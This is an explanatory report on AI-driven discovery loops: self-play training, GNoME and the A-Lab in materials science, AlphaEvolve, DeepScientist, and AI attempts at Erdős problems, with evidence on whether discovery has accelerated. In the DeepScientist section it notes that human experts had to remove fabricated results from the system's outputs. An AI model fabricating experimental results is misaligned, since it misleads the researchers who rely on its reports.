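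The Solver's attempts at a problem also need to vary. When Bailey and colleagues used one common training method, their Solver began to give nearly the same response on every attempt. It then solved each problem either every time or never, so the Conjecturer earned no reward and stopped learning.

Model collapse is the extreme form of this loss. Suppose that a model learns from 100 texts, copies their mixture exactly and writes the 100 texts for the next round. Some kinds of text will be missing from a sample by chance, and they can never return. If variety means the chance that two randomly chosen texts are of different kinds, then on average each round multiplies it by

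1 − 1/100 = 0.99

After 100 rounds, about 37% of the original variety remains, and eventually none does. If each text instead has a 10% chance of coming from the original human collection, lost kinds of text can return, and average variety settles at about 95% of its starting level. A small share of real data therefore prevents most of the loss, although actual models also make errors that this calculation leaves out.

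A reliable check keeps bad output out of the training data, but it doesn't guarantee variety, since a thousand correct solutions can all use the same method.

Huang and colleagues mixed R-Zero's questions with human-labeled ones. Averaged over ten tests, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.3 when trained on its own questions, 45.0 on human ones and 45.7 on both. Using R-Zero first and human data afterward worked better still, beating human data alone by 2.35 points. The mixed-data scores come from the third round, before R-Zero's decline, so they don't show whether human data would have prevented the decline.

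Zenil and colleagues warn that science itself could narrow in a similar way if researchers reuse generated results uncritically.

### New abilities or better odds

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to solve new problems, or it may only make it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart by allowing many attempts. If a model has probability q of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

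1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem on 0.5% of its attempts will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. If training raises the success rate to 50%, the model appears to have gained an ability, even though it could already find the solution.

In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University used this test to argue that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities. Their trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when both had many attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more. Training seemed to have favored the solutions that worked most often at the expense of rarer ones.

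Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion a month later. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible, since short training on familiar problems may improve existing abilities, while longer training on more varied problems may add new ones.

Counting attempts also has weaknesses. On questions with short numerical answers, a model with hundreds of attempts may guess correctly without sound reasoning. A language model also gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in the strictest sense its training can hardly ever create a new solution. A feedback loop depends on whether training makes a solution common enough to find and learn from. Raising a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred would be sharpening in the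 strict sense, but the next round of training would find that solution far more often.

Bailey and colleagues provide newer evidence, using Lean to check proofs, which rules out lucky guesses. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 of their problems unsolved after 4 million attempts, and self-play solved almost 10% of these after 8 million. The comparison is biased toward self-play, because it had twice as many attempts and the team selected problems that the other method had failed to solve. A second run of ordinary reinforcement learning might also have solved some of them.

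Self-play also beat repeated sampling from the original model without further training, which is the better comparison. This suggests that training on intermediate problems can lead to solutions that more attempts alone would not have found. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model. But the larger model had only four attempts at each problem, while the smaller one had about 1,600 and could learn from its successes. The smaller model had also gone through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean before the experiment began, so the result doesn't show how much of its ability came from reinforcement learning and how much from what it first learned from human text.

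## Materials discovery: GNoME's predictions and the A-Lab's experiments

To find out whether a new compound will form in a furnace, materials scientists must either calculate an answer, which is fast but approximate, or try to make the compound, which is slow. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published papers describing a feedback loop of each kind. Google DeepMind's GNoME searched for stable crystals by calculation, and the A-Lab in Berkeley used robots to make compounds that earlier calculations had predicted.

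### Adam and its fifteen genes

Robots had closed the loop with real experiments years earlier. In 2009, Ross King's group described Adam, a robot scientist that investigated which yeast genes code for which enzymes. Adam grew yeast strains that each lacked one gene and measured how well they grew with different nutrients. If a strain needs a nutrient that ordinary yeast makes for itself, the missing gene probably codes for an enzyme that helps make it. Adam used each result to revise its hypotheses and pick the next experiment.

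Adam's builders had fixed a great deal in advance. Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, note that Adam worked with a single yeast strain, 15 gene deletions and a very small pool of hypotheses, all of the same form. People still moved some of the sample plates by hand. Adam could have tested every hypothesis in the pool, so choosing experiments well could reduce the number needed but could not lead to hypotheses outside it. The companion review, *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020), finds that machines are nearly always restricted in this way, to a part of the search space much smaller than the whole.

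### How GNoME finds stable crystals

A crystal counts as stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. For example, if a new crystal has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom and the lowest-energy mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition has −0.95, the crystal is stable by 0.05 electronvolts, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom. If somebody later finds compounds whose mixture has an energy of −1.02, the crystal becomes unstable by 20 meV per atom, although its own energy hasn't changed. The convex hull is the set of compounds for which no mixture of the same composition has a lower energy.

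Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard way to calculate these energies from quantum mechanics. It is too slow to apply to every conceivable crystal, so GNoME uses a neural network to decide which ones are worth calculating. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Programs generate candidates. One method takes a known crystal and replaces some or all atoms of one element with another element, which produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. Another method proposes only a chemical formula.
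2. The network predicts each candidate's energy, and the system keeps those that look stable or nearly stable.
3. DFT calculates the energy of the remaining candidates while letting the atoms settle into better positions. For a bare formula, it starts from 100 random arrangements of the atoms.
4. The team retrains the networks on the results and adds the stable crystals to the stock from which the next candidates come.

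Each round therefore improves both the filter and the supply of candidates. GNoME started with about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, an existing database, just as AlphaFold 2 started with an archive that other people had built. But GNoME, unlike AlphaFold 2, could produce as much new data as its computing power allowed, without waiting for a laboratory.

### What improved over six rounds

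| | At the start | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Network's average error in energy | 21 meV per atom | 11 meV per atom |
| Selected crystals that DFT found stable | under 6% | over 80% |
| Selected formulas with a stable arrangement among 100 tries | under 3% | about 33% |

At a hit rate of 6%, the loop needs about 17 candidates for each stable crystal, compared with 1.25 at 80%, so the same number of DFT calculations yields about 13 times as many stable crystals. This is a clear case of earlier rounds improving later ones. But a hit rate can't exceed 100%, so perfecting the filter would yield only 25% more stable crystals per calculation. There is more room for improvement when the system starts from a formula, since two thirds of those searches still fail.

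The error shrank as a power law of the amount of training data:

error = a / N^b

Here N is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants. Under this law, each halving of the error requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If the fall from 21 to 11 meV took ten times as much data, for example, a fall to about 6 meV would take another tenfold increase. Merchant and colleagues see no sign that the law is about to break down, and they expect further rounds to find more crystals, but each further halving of the error would need far more additional data than the last.

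Feedback was only part of the reason hit rates rose, because the researchers were also changing the process. They relaxed the rules for replacing atoms, for example, after finding that strict rules excluded too many candidates. The network that works from formulas reached its 33% hit rate only after they noticed that many of its training examples were misleading, a problem the loop had no means of diagnosing. For some formulas, few of the 100 calculations had finished, so the lowest energy found was often too high. Keeping only formulas with at least ten finished calculations cut the network's error from 60 to 40 meV per atom.

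### Stable, new and useful

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Many then displaced one another, as in the example above, leaving 381,000, or about one in six, on the updated convex hull. Older crystals bring the total on the hull to 421,000. The hit rate compares candidates with the Materials Project, so a crystal could count as a hit and later lose its place to another GNoME crystal. GNoME also displaced at least 5,000 crystals that earlier databases had listed as stable, and future searches will presumably displace some of GNoME's.

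DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), presents 380,000 of the crystals as stable materials that could power future technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) call the work "an exciting advance" but find "scant evidence" for its claims when they look for compounds that are both new and useful. Solid-state chemists count a compound as a discovery if it has a new composition or crystal structure, and only a fraction of such compounds ever become useful.

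The best support for GNoME's predictions in the GNoME paper is a comparison with experiments. Merchant and colleagues searched the main archive of experimental crystal structures and found 4,180 entries with a readable structure and the same formula as a GNoME crystal. The structures matched in 736 of them, or about 18%. Other scientists had made these 736 crystals independently, which supports the method, but only 184 dated from after the project began, so the matches are weak evidence of novelty. The team used strict matching and regards 736 as a probable lower bound. Some of the mismatches may also be forms that exist only at high temperature, whereas GNoME's calculations assume absolute zero. Still, 18% is much lower than the 91% agreement with structures recently added to the Materials Project, which come from the same kind of calculation as GNoME's.

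The evidence that the new crystals are useful is also computational. A screen picked out 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier study had found. Battery makers need such materials, so these candidates are worth testing, but someone still has to make each one and measure how well it conducts. Merchant and colleagues say that which crystals can be made at all is still an open problem.

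### Seventeen days in the A-Lab

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, set out to make predicted compounds automatically. They took candidates from the Materials Project, excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and removed compounds that would react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

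For each target compound, the A-Lab begins with up to five recipes based on the literature, each specifying a set of starting powders and a temperature. One model, trained on 33,343 published procedures, finds known compounds similar to the target and selects the powders that chemists used to make them. A second model predicts the temperature.

Robots then weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dry the mixture and load it into one of four furnaces. Each furnace holds up to eight samples. It warms them slowly to 300 °C, heats them faster to the recipe's temperature and holds them there for four hours. After cooling, robots grind the product and measure it with X-rays for eight minutes.

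Crystals scatter X-rays at characteristic angles, so the measured pattern shows which compounds a sample contains. Chemists normally compare it with earlier measurements, but the A-Lab had none for its targets, so it used patterns simulated from the predicted structures. A neural network identified the compounds that best matched the measured pattern. A second program then estimated how much of each compound was present using Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a calculated pattern until it fits the measured one as closely as possible.

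If the target makes up less than half of the product under every recipe, an algorithm called ARROWS3 searches for a better one. It repeats a failed recipe at 300 °C lower to identify the intermediate compounds that form along the way. It treats solids as reacting two at a time, so it can infer which pair produced each intermediate. It then selects starting powders that avoid the unhelpful pairs and leave plenty of energy to drive the final step. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first route passed through compounds that would release only 8 meV per atom when they turned into the target. Different powders led to an intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

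The corrected article reports that the A-Lab made 36 of its 57 targets in 17 days. It tested 353 recipes, about 30% of which produced their target. Recipes from the literature produced 30 of the 36. ARROWS3 improved the yield for nine targets, including the other six, which no earlier recipe had produced at all. The feedback therefore added six compounds to the 30 that the A-Lab could make without it.

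The A-Lab carried knowledge from one target to the next. It recorded 88 different reactions between pairs of compounds and used this record in all later experiments. If a new set of powders produced intermediates that had already failed to yield the target, the lab skipped the remaining tests. This cut the number of recipes to search by up to 80% when many sets of powders led to the same intermediates. The record and its benefit could keep growing over months of operation, but the article doesn't compare success rates early in the 17 days and at the end.

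Eleven of the 17 targets the A-Lab definitely failed to make had reaction steps that were too slow. A chemist would grind such a sample again and heat it longer or hotter, but the A-Lab's algorithm couldn't choose to do this. When the researchers did it by hand, they obtained two more targets.

Three other failures probably came from errors in the DFT calculations that had selected the targets. According to DFT, a lanthanum manganese oxide that chemists have often made is unstable by 120 meV per atom, about eleven times GNoME's final prediction error of 11 meV. That error measures how well the network predicts DFT energies, so where DFT is wrong, more DFT data would train the network to repeat the mistake more precisely. A slow experimental loop can expose such mistakes, and Szymanski and colleagues recommend using it that way. The researchers still had to work out what had gone wrong in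 each calculation.

### What had the A-Lab made?

The article was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, plus two more after human intervention. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They judged that the A-Lab had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known.

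Their main objection concerns disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element occupies its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random, as when potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt. DFT needs a whole atom in every position, so the Materials Project lists only ordered structures. A disordered material that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered one. The two versions give similar X-ray patterns, which may be impossible to tell apart if the elements have nearly the same number of electrons. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. Other patterns matched mixtures of known compounds better than they matched the target, and some of the fits were too poor to support any conclusion.

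They also criticize the logic of the test, because a laboratory that looks only for signs of its target will often find them. To claim a new compound, the laboratory must show that known compounds can't explain the same evidence.

*Nature* published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) in response to these concerns. Szymanski and colleagues write that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the paper's title. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes among 57 targets. They then refitted the X-ray patterns by hand to check whether any known compound could explain them. This analysis, which reviewers examined, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and was inconclusive for the other four.

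In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues give up the claim of discovery but keep most of the claim of successful synthesis. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, because they count a target as made even if the product is a partly disordered version of it. That standard is reasonable for judging whether robots can get from a prediction to a synthesized material, but too lenient for judging whether they have found anything new. Leeman and colleagues' standard is the right one for judging novelty.

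The dispute also affects the feedback loop, because the A-Lab's reading of the X-ray pattern determines whether it tries again and which reactions go into its record. A false success ends the search too early, and a wrong identification can mislead later searches. If one in ten reported successes is doubtful even by the team's own count, a laboratory that ran for years would need a better check, such as measuring the product's composition as well as its structure.

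### Two hundred thousand calculations or 21 experiments a day

Merchant and colleagues don't say how long their search took, but they mention "hundreds of millions" of DFT calculations. The search built on copies of databases from March and June 2021, and the paper appeared in November 2023. If GNoME's search used at least 200 million calculations and took at most 1,000 days, it averaged at least 200,000 calculations a day, a rate that can be compared with the A-Lab's.

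| | GNoME | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | at least 200 million calculations | 353 recipes |
| Time | at most about 1,000 days | 17 days |
| Tests per day | at least 200,000 | 21 |
| Successes | 381,000 stable crystals | 36 compounds |
| Successes per day | at least 380 | 2.1 |

GNoME ran roughly 10,000 times as many tests per day as the A-Lab. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because GNoME's total probably counts every step in calculating how the atoms of one crystal settle into place. GNoME produced successes about 180 times as fast, but it used far more equipment than one laboratory, and a calculated crystal is a much smaller achievement than a synthesized powder.

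The furnaces largely set the A-Lab's pace. For a recipe at 1,000 °C, heating and holding take about seven hours, and cooling takes longer. The X-ray machine needs only eight minutes per sample, so it could in principle measure 180 a day. Better algorithms can reduce the number of recipes per target, but they can't shorten the four-hour hold unless they find that a shorter one works. At 57 targets in 17 days, one A-Lab would need more than 300 years to attempt all of GNoME's stable crystals, including many it can't handle.

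Other techniques are faster. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, describes a German group's AMANDA platform, which makes thin-film solar cells from solution and tests them. One of its production lines can handle an estimated 216 devices per working day, ten times the A-Lab's rate. The group's SPINBOT robot improved perovskite solar cells by varying ten settings in their preparation, reaching efficiencies above 23%, but the robot itself did not improve.

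### Newer closed loops

The newer self-driving laboratories mostly follow the same pattern. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) groups the A-Lab with two other platforms, RoboChem and CRESt. All three can run long series of experiments and adjust their settings based on the results, but people define the goal and the range of settings. When an experiment gives a strange result, these platforms try other settings rather than revise the theory behind the search. The A-Lab is a partial exception because it infers which reactions took place, but its designers supplied its central assumption, that solids react in pairs, and none of its results could lead it to drop that assumption.

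Companies have continued to announce predicted materials, and disorder has remained a problem. Microsoft presented a generative model, MatterGen, along with TaCr2O6, a compound the model had proposed and chemists then made in the laboratory. In the sample, tantalum and chromium shared the same positions. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, uses this example to argue that such tools still tend to mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. Making a compound proves that a prediction led to something real, but not that the prediction was correct or the compound new.

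The clearest published example from 2026 of a closed loop whose ideas improve from round to round comes from psychology, where experiments are quick. The preprint *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system built to study how people choose between products that several experts have rated. Language models write two competing theories as short programs and design an experiment for which the theories predict different choices. The system then recruits participants online, compares their choices with both predictions, and revises or replaces the weaker theory.

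After five cycles and 250 participants, the error of the best theory fell almost tenfold, from 0.093 to 0.0097. The resulting theories also outperformed the established ones in studies the system had not used. In a second setting, AutoCog proposed that each additional point in a rating affects people's choices less than the one before, and a separate study with new participants confirmed this prediction.

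Later theories were better because AutoCog could build on earlier failures. This goes further than adjusting temperatures, since a theory could be almost any program with the right inputs and outputs. But the researchers had chosen the task, the range of possible experiments and the two starting theories. The language model stayed the same throughout, so AutoCog did not get better at inventing theories, even though its theories had improved after five cycles. It also tended to produce theories its language model had already learned. In tests with simulated participants, it recovered several familiar strategies within five cycles but needed 20 to get close to some unusual ones.

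Merchant and colleagues used the atomic forces from GNoME's density functional theory (DFT) calculations, which covered a very wide range of crystals, to train a general model of how atoms move. For a crystal with 50 atoms, the model needs about 14 milliseconds per step on one graphics processor. It gave good results for compounds that were not in its training data, and even for melted ones, which DFT can simulate only for very short times. Such a model could replace some of the DFT calculations in a later search, so that the results of one search would improve the tools for the next. Merchant and colleagues tested it for screening battery materials, but not as a replacement for DFT in the search itself.

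Experiments are becoming very easy to propose. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic and told them to make progress. In five areas of optimization theory and physical science, the agents wrote notes, drafts and proofs faster than the two researchers could check them. In a sixth area, the agents proposed laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out.

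## Automated search in mathematics and programming

The A-Lab needed hours of furnace time for every recipe it tried. In mathematics and programming, a computer can test an idea much faster, by running a program and timing it or by checking a proof in Lean. These fields come closest to Go because their evaluators are reliable and fast. If fast checking is enough to make discovery speed itself up, the effect should appear in these fields first.

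### How AlphaEvolve edits programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models improve programs by editing their code. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores any candidate. If the goal is to schedule jobs in a data center, the evaluator could replay a day's recorded jobs and measure how much capacity each candidate wastes.

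The language models read the current program and its score, then propose changes. The evaluator runs every changed version and stores its score. A selection rule then picks promising versions, sometimes combining several, as the starting point for the next round of edits. Many edits make the program worse, but a bad edit wastes only the computing needed to reject it.

AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the games it played, but AlphaEvolve's language models don't change during a search. Only the program improves, so a search can run out of changes that those models can generate.

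### One multiplication fewer

The school method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to 4 by 4 matrices, first to their 2 by 2 blocks and then within the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and works for complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this AlphaEvolve's most striking result. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38 and beat it in 14.

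Saving one multiplication out of 49 matters because programmers can apply the method repeatedly, to blocks within blocks. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns allows five levels, and (48/49)^5 is about 0.90, so the new method saves about 10% of the multiplications. The original version needed complex numbers, which are slower to multiply than real numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that requirement within weeks. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) then reduced the accompanying additions and other simple operations to 204.

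A harder problem is how fast the work grows with the size of the matrix. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about n^ω operations, where ω is 3 for the school method and 2.81 for Strassen's. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best proven bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first reformulated the optimization problem behind the previous record so that a computer could adjust about 7 million numbers, up from about 25,000 in earlier work. This gave about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve then gave the rest by improving the optimization program.

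The last three improvements to the bound, including this one, were 0.000314, 0.000213 and 0.000162. All progress in the past 40 years has relied on a single technique, the laser method, and the latest gain came from finding better settings for it. The optimization problem also grows extremely fast with each added level of the method. The small gains may therefore mean that this technique is nearly exhausted, while a different one could still lower ω a great deal.

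### Savings of about one percent

AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models, and Google has used it to speed up their training. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of Gemini's code by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the time that this code takes, so the code must have accounted for only about 5% of training time, the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

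AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. This is valuable at Google's scale, but it is a lasting one-time gain, so it doesn't make computing resources grow faster every year.

The two savings feed back into AlphaEvolve, which found them, but only weakly. Together they give Google at most about 1.7% more useful computing for training Gemini. Doubling the useful computing this way would take about 41 compounding improvements of the same size, and AlphaEvolve would have to keep finding new code to improve. People also choose the targets and check the changes, and AlphaEvolve benefits only once Google has trained another model.

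### DeepScientist's 21 successes

Most research ideas take more resources to test than a change to a short program. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system for choosing which ideas are worth those resources. It ran for about a month on three problems in AI research: finding the agent responsible when a group of agents fails, making language models generate text faster, and detecting AI-written text. For each problem, the researchers gave it a leading published method and working code.

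In DeepScientist, language models propose ideas, and another language model rates each one from 0 to 100 for usefulness, quality and how much could be learned by testing it. The system selects the idea with the highest weighted total, and a coding agent implements it and runs the experiment. DeepScientist stores the results, including failures, and uses them when it proposes further ideas.

DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100. Only 21 worked, or about 2% of those tested. The project used more than 20,000 GPU-hours, nearly 1,000 for each success.

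The gains varied widely. The best new text detector raised the standard accuracy score from 0.800 to 0.863 and took about half as long. Text generation sped up by only 1.9%. Accuracy at finding the responsible agent rose from 16.7% to 47.5% on one test, which Weng and colleagues report as a 183.7% improvement. But the old method reached 38.8% with a different language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, so much of the apparent gain comes from a weak starting point.

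Weng and colleagues found that the number of successes grew almost in proportion to the computing they supplied, with no plateau or acceleration over the range they tested. The system was not fully automated, because three human experts checked the outputs and removed fabricated results.

### Screening 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the 700 problems listed there as open to an AI agent called Aletheia (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and its built-in checker, also a language model, selected the ones worth human attention.

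| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Attempted by Aletheia | 700 |
| Potentially correct, according to its checker | 212 |
| Clearly right or wrong, according to mathematicians | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 graded solutions, 137 were fundamentally wrong, so the AI checker was a poor evaluator. Lean could have caught those errors, but it could not have detected that 50 correct proofs answered a misread or badly worded question, or that nine problems had already been solved. One of those nine was a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese Mathematical Olympiad selection test.

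The researchers spent longer searching the literature than checking the mathematics. They once counted as many as nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as they and outside experts found earlier work. They judged that none of the four would make a research paper on its own, and that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include solutions found in the literature and many of the 700 may not really have been open.

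### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Companies usually announce successes without listing the problems their systems failed to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom removed this bias by choosing 68 conjectures in advance. Bloom picked problems that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. For each conjecture, each AI system had one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours to prove or disprove the exact statement in Lean.

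GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, solved two of the benchmark's problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The benchmark may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model that finds a valid argument must also translate it into Lean, sometimes after rebuilding standard theorems that Lean's library lacks.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought the total number of solutions to five. One of these answers a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. The powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction brought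 it down to about 22% of 2^n, and Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

Repeated attempts helped with some conjectures but not with most. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while two others yielded one solution each in three attempts. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures and all failed, which suggests an average chance of success below 2% per attempt. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved, although some of that money went to solving the same conjectures again.

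This apparent plateau was brief. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. Astra had reached the limit of its capacity. The jump could have come from a stronger model, a larger computing budget or both.

### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. Anyone can recheck these proofs in Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI has warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

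Epoch AI counts the release's solutions to its benchmark problems as valid, and Bloom had reviewed or selected the formal statements of those problems beforehand. This is useful outside support for the part of the release that overlaps with the benchmark. But the benchmark has only 68 conjectures, so even agreement on all 17 solved ones would be weak evidence that the other manuscripts are correct.

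Three earlier announcements had gone through different amounts of checking:

- In August 2026, Anthropic reported a result about the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain special points of a function all lie on one line. Its model proved that more than 66% of them do, up from about 42%. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that reviewers and Lean checked the proof, and that a later independent proof reached the same bound by a different method.
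- On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, all with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none had gone through peer review.
- On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents had worked on it for 88 hours, and Lean had checked the result. Mathematicians' review of the 166-page report was still incomplete later that month.

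The second proof of the Riemann result is the strongest of these checks, since two different arguments are unlikely to contain the same hidden mistake. Results without Lean proofs need more caution. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, dropped one supposedly solved problem after an audit found a fault in the preprint containing the solution.

In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* stated that there was still no generally accepted case of an AI system making a mathematical discovery on its own outside highly constrained searches. That judgment was out of date within months, even allowing for the doubts about individual results.

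### Has the pace of discovery changed?

A field can produce spectacular results without advancing faster overall. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, looked for a speedup in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR, 2026), published in August. It compared public records in computer security, mathematics and algorithms from before and after January 2026.

The clearest change was in security flaws. METR counted reports for four widely used products or companies:

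| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Annual rate relative to 2025 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times | at least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times | 26 |

Two databases covering software more broadly also showed a sharp rise in reported flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly, by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with 45% for all reported flaws. Attacks can come months after a report, so that gap may narrow. The rise in reports doesn't require a feedback loop, since companies were spending far more on AI searches for flaws, and finding one flaw usually does little to help find the next.

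METR tracked new mathematics papers, Erdős problems and five other lists of open problems, including those of David Hilbert, Stephen Smale and Ben Green. It concluded that discovery had probably accelerated somewhat. In 2026, AI helped resolve three problems from the five lists, including the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's. Solutions to Erdős problems had also increased, but METR considered the dates unreliable and couldn't explain why the rise had begun in 2024.

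The number of new combinatorics papers per month nearly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but a paper can contain very little. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no sign that papers on the preprint server arXiv contained more theorems, figures or tables than before late 2022. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects claims of AI-assisted solutions, warns against treating its list as a count of problems solved.

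METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms. It used seven series:

- the time needed to train a small language model (the NanoGPT speedrun)
- the time needed to train an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset
- the compression of a large file of Wikipedia text
- the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems
- the best known solutions to a public library of such problems
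- the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware
- the matrix multiplication exponent ω

AI set the latest acknowledged record for CIFAR-10 training speed, cutting the time by about 23%, and has made five contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun. Neither series of records has clearly changed pace. The chess engine Stockfish has kept gaining around 50 Elo points a year. METR's series for ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, ends in 2024, but adding the AlphaEvolve result would only extend the run of small improvements.

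METR found this puzzling because AI systems had already beaten several individual records cheaply. It suggested four possible reasons for the difference between fields: how much people spend on AI searches, how well each field suits language models, how much companies keep secret, and how good the records are. Secrecy could matter a great deal for algorithms that help train AI models, since laboratories have good reason not to publish them. METR's data, which AI agents gathered, may contain errors, and they end before OpenAI's largest mathematical claims.

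### Do agents stall where people keep improving?

Roberta Raileanu, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, has argued that AI agents stall on long projects. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), a report on her talk, describes agents and human experts working on the same open problems. The agents improve quickly at first and then level off, while the experts keep improving when both are given more time and computing power.

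The report doesn't name the experiment behind this comparison, but it describes MLGym, a set of research tasks that Raileanu's team built. Agents improved their MLGym scores by adjusting settings and swapping model designs, without inventing methods that an expert would adopt. This supports her point about originality, but it doesn't show that people would have kept improving for longer than the agents did.

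The best-known experiment showing the pattern she describes is METR's RE-Bench, from 2024. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts on AI research tasks when each had two hours, but the experts scored about twice as high as the agents when each had a total of 32 hours. Both sides divided the 32 hours among separate attempts, so the human gain came partly from picking the best of several people's work. The agents also used models that are now two years old.

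*An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses a similar argument by Tom Cunningham of METR, who compares agents and people to the hare and the tortoise. If agents find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down, a laboratory should use agents first and people afterward. AI could then save a lot of work without making progress explode, as long as people remained better at what was left.

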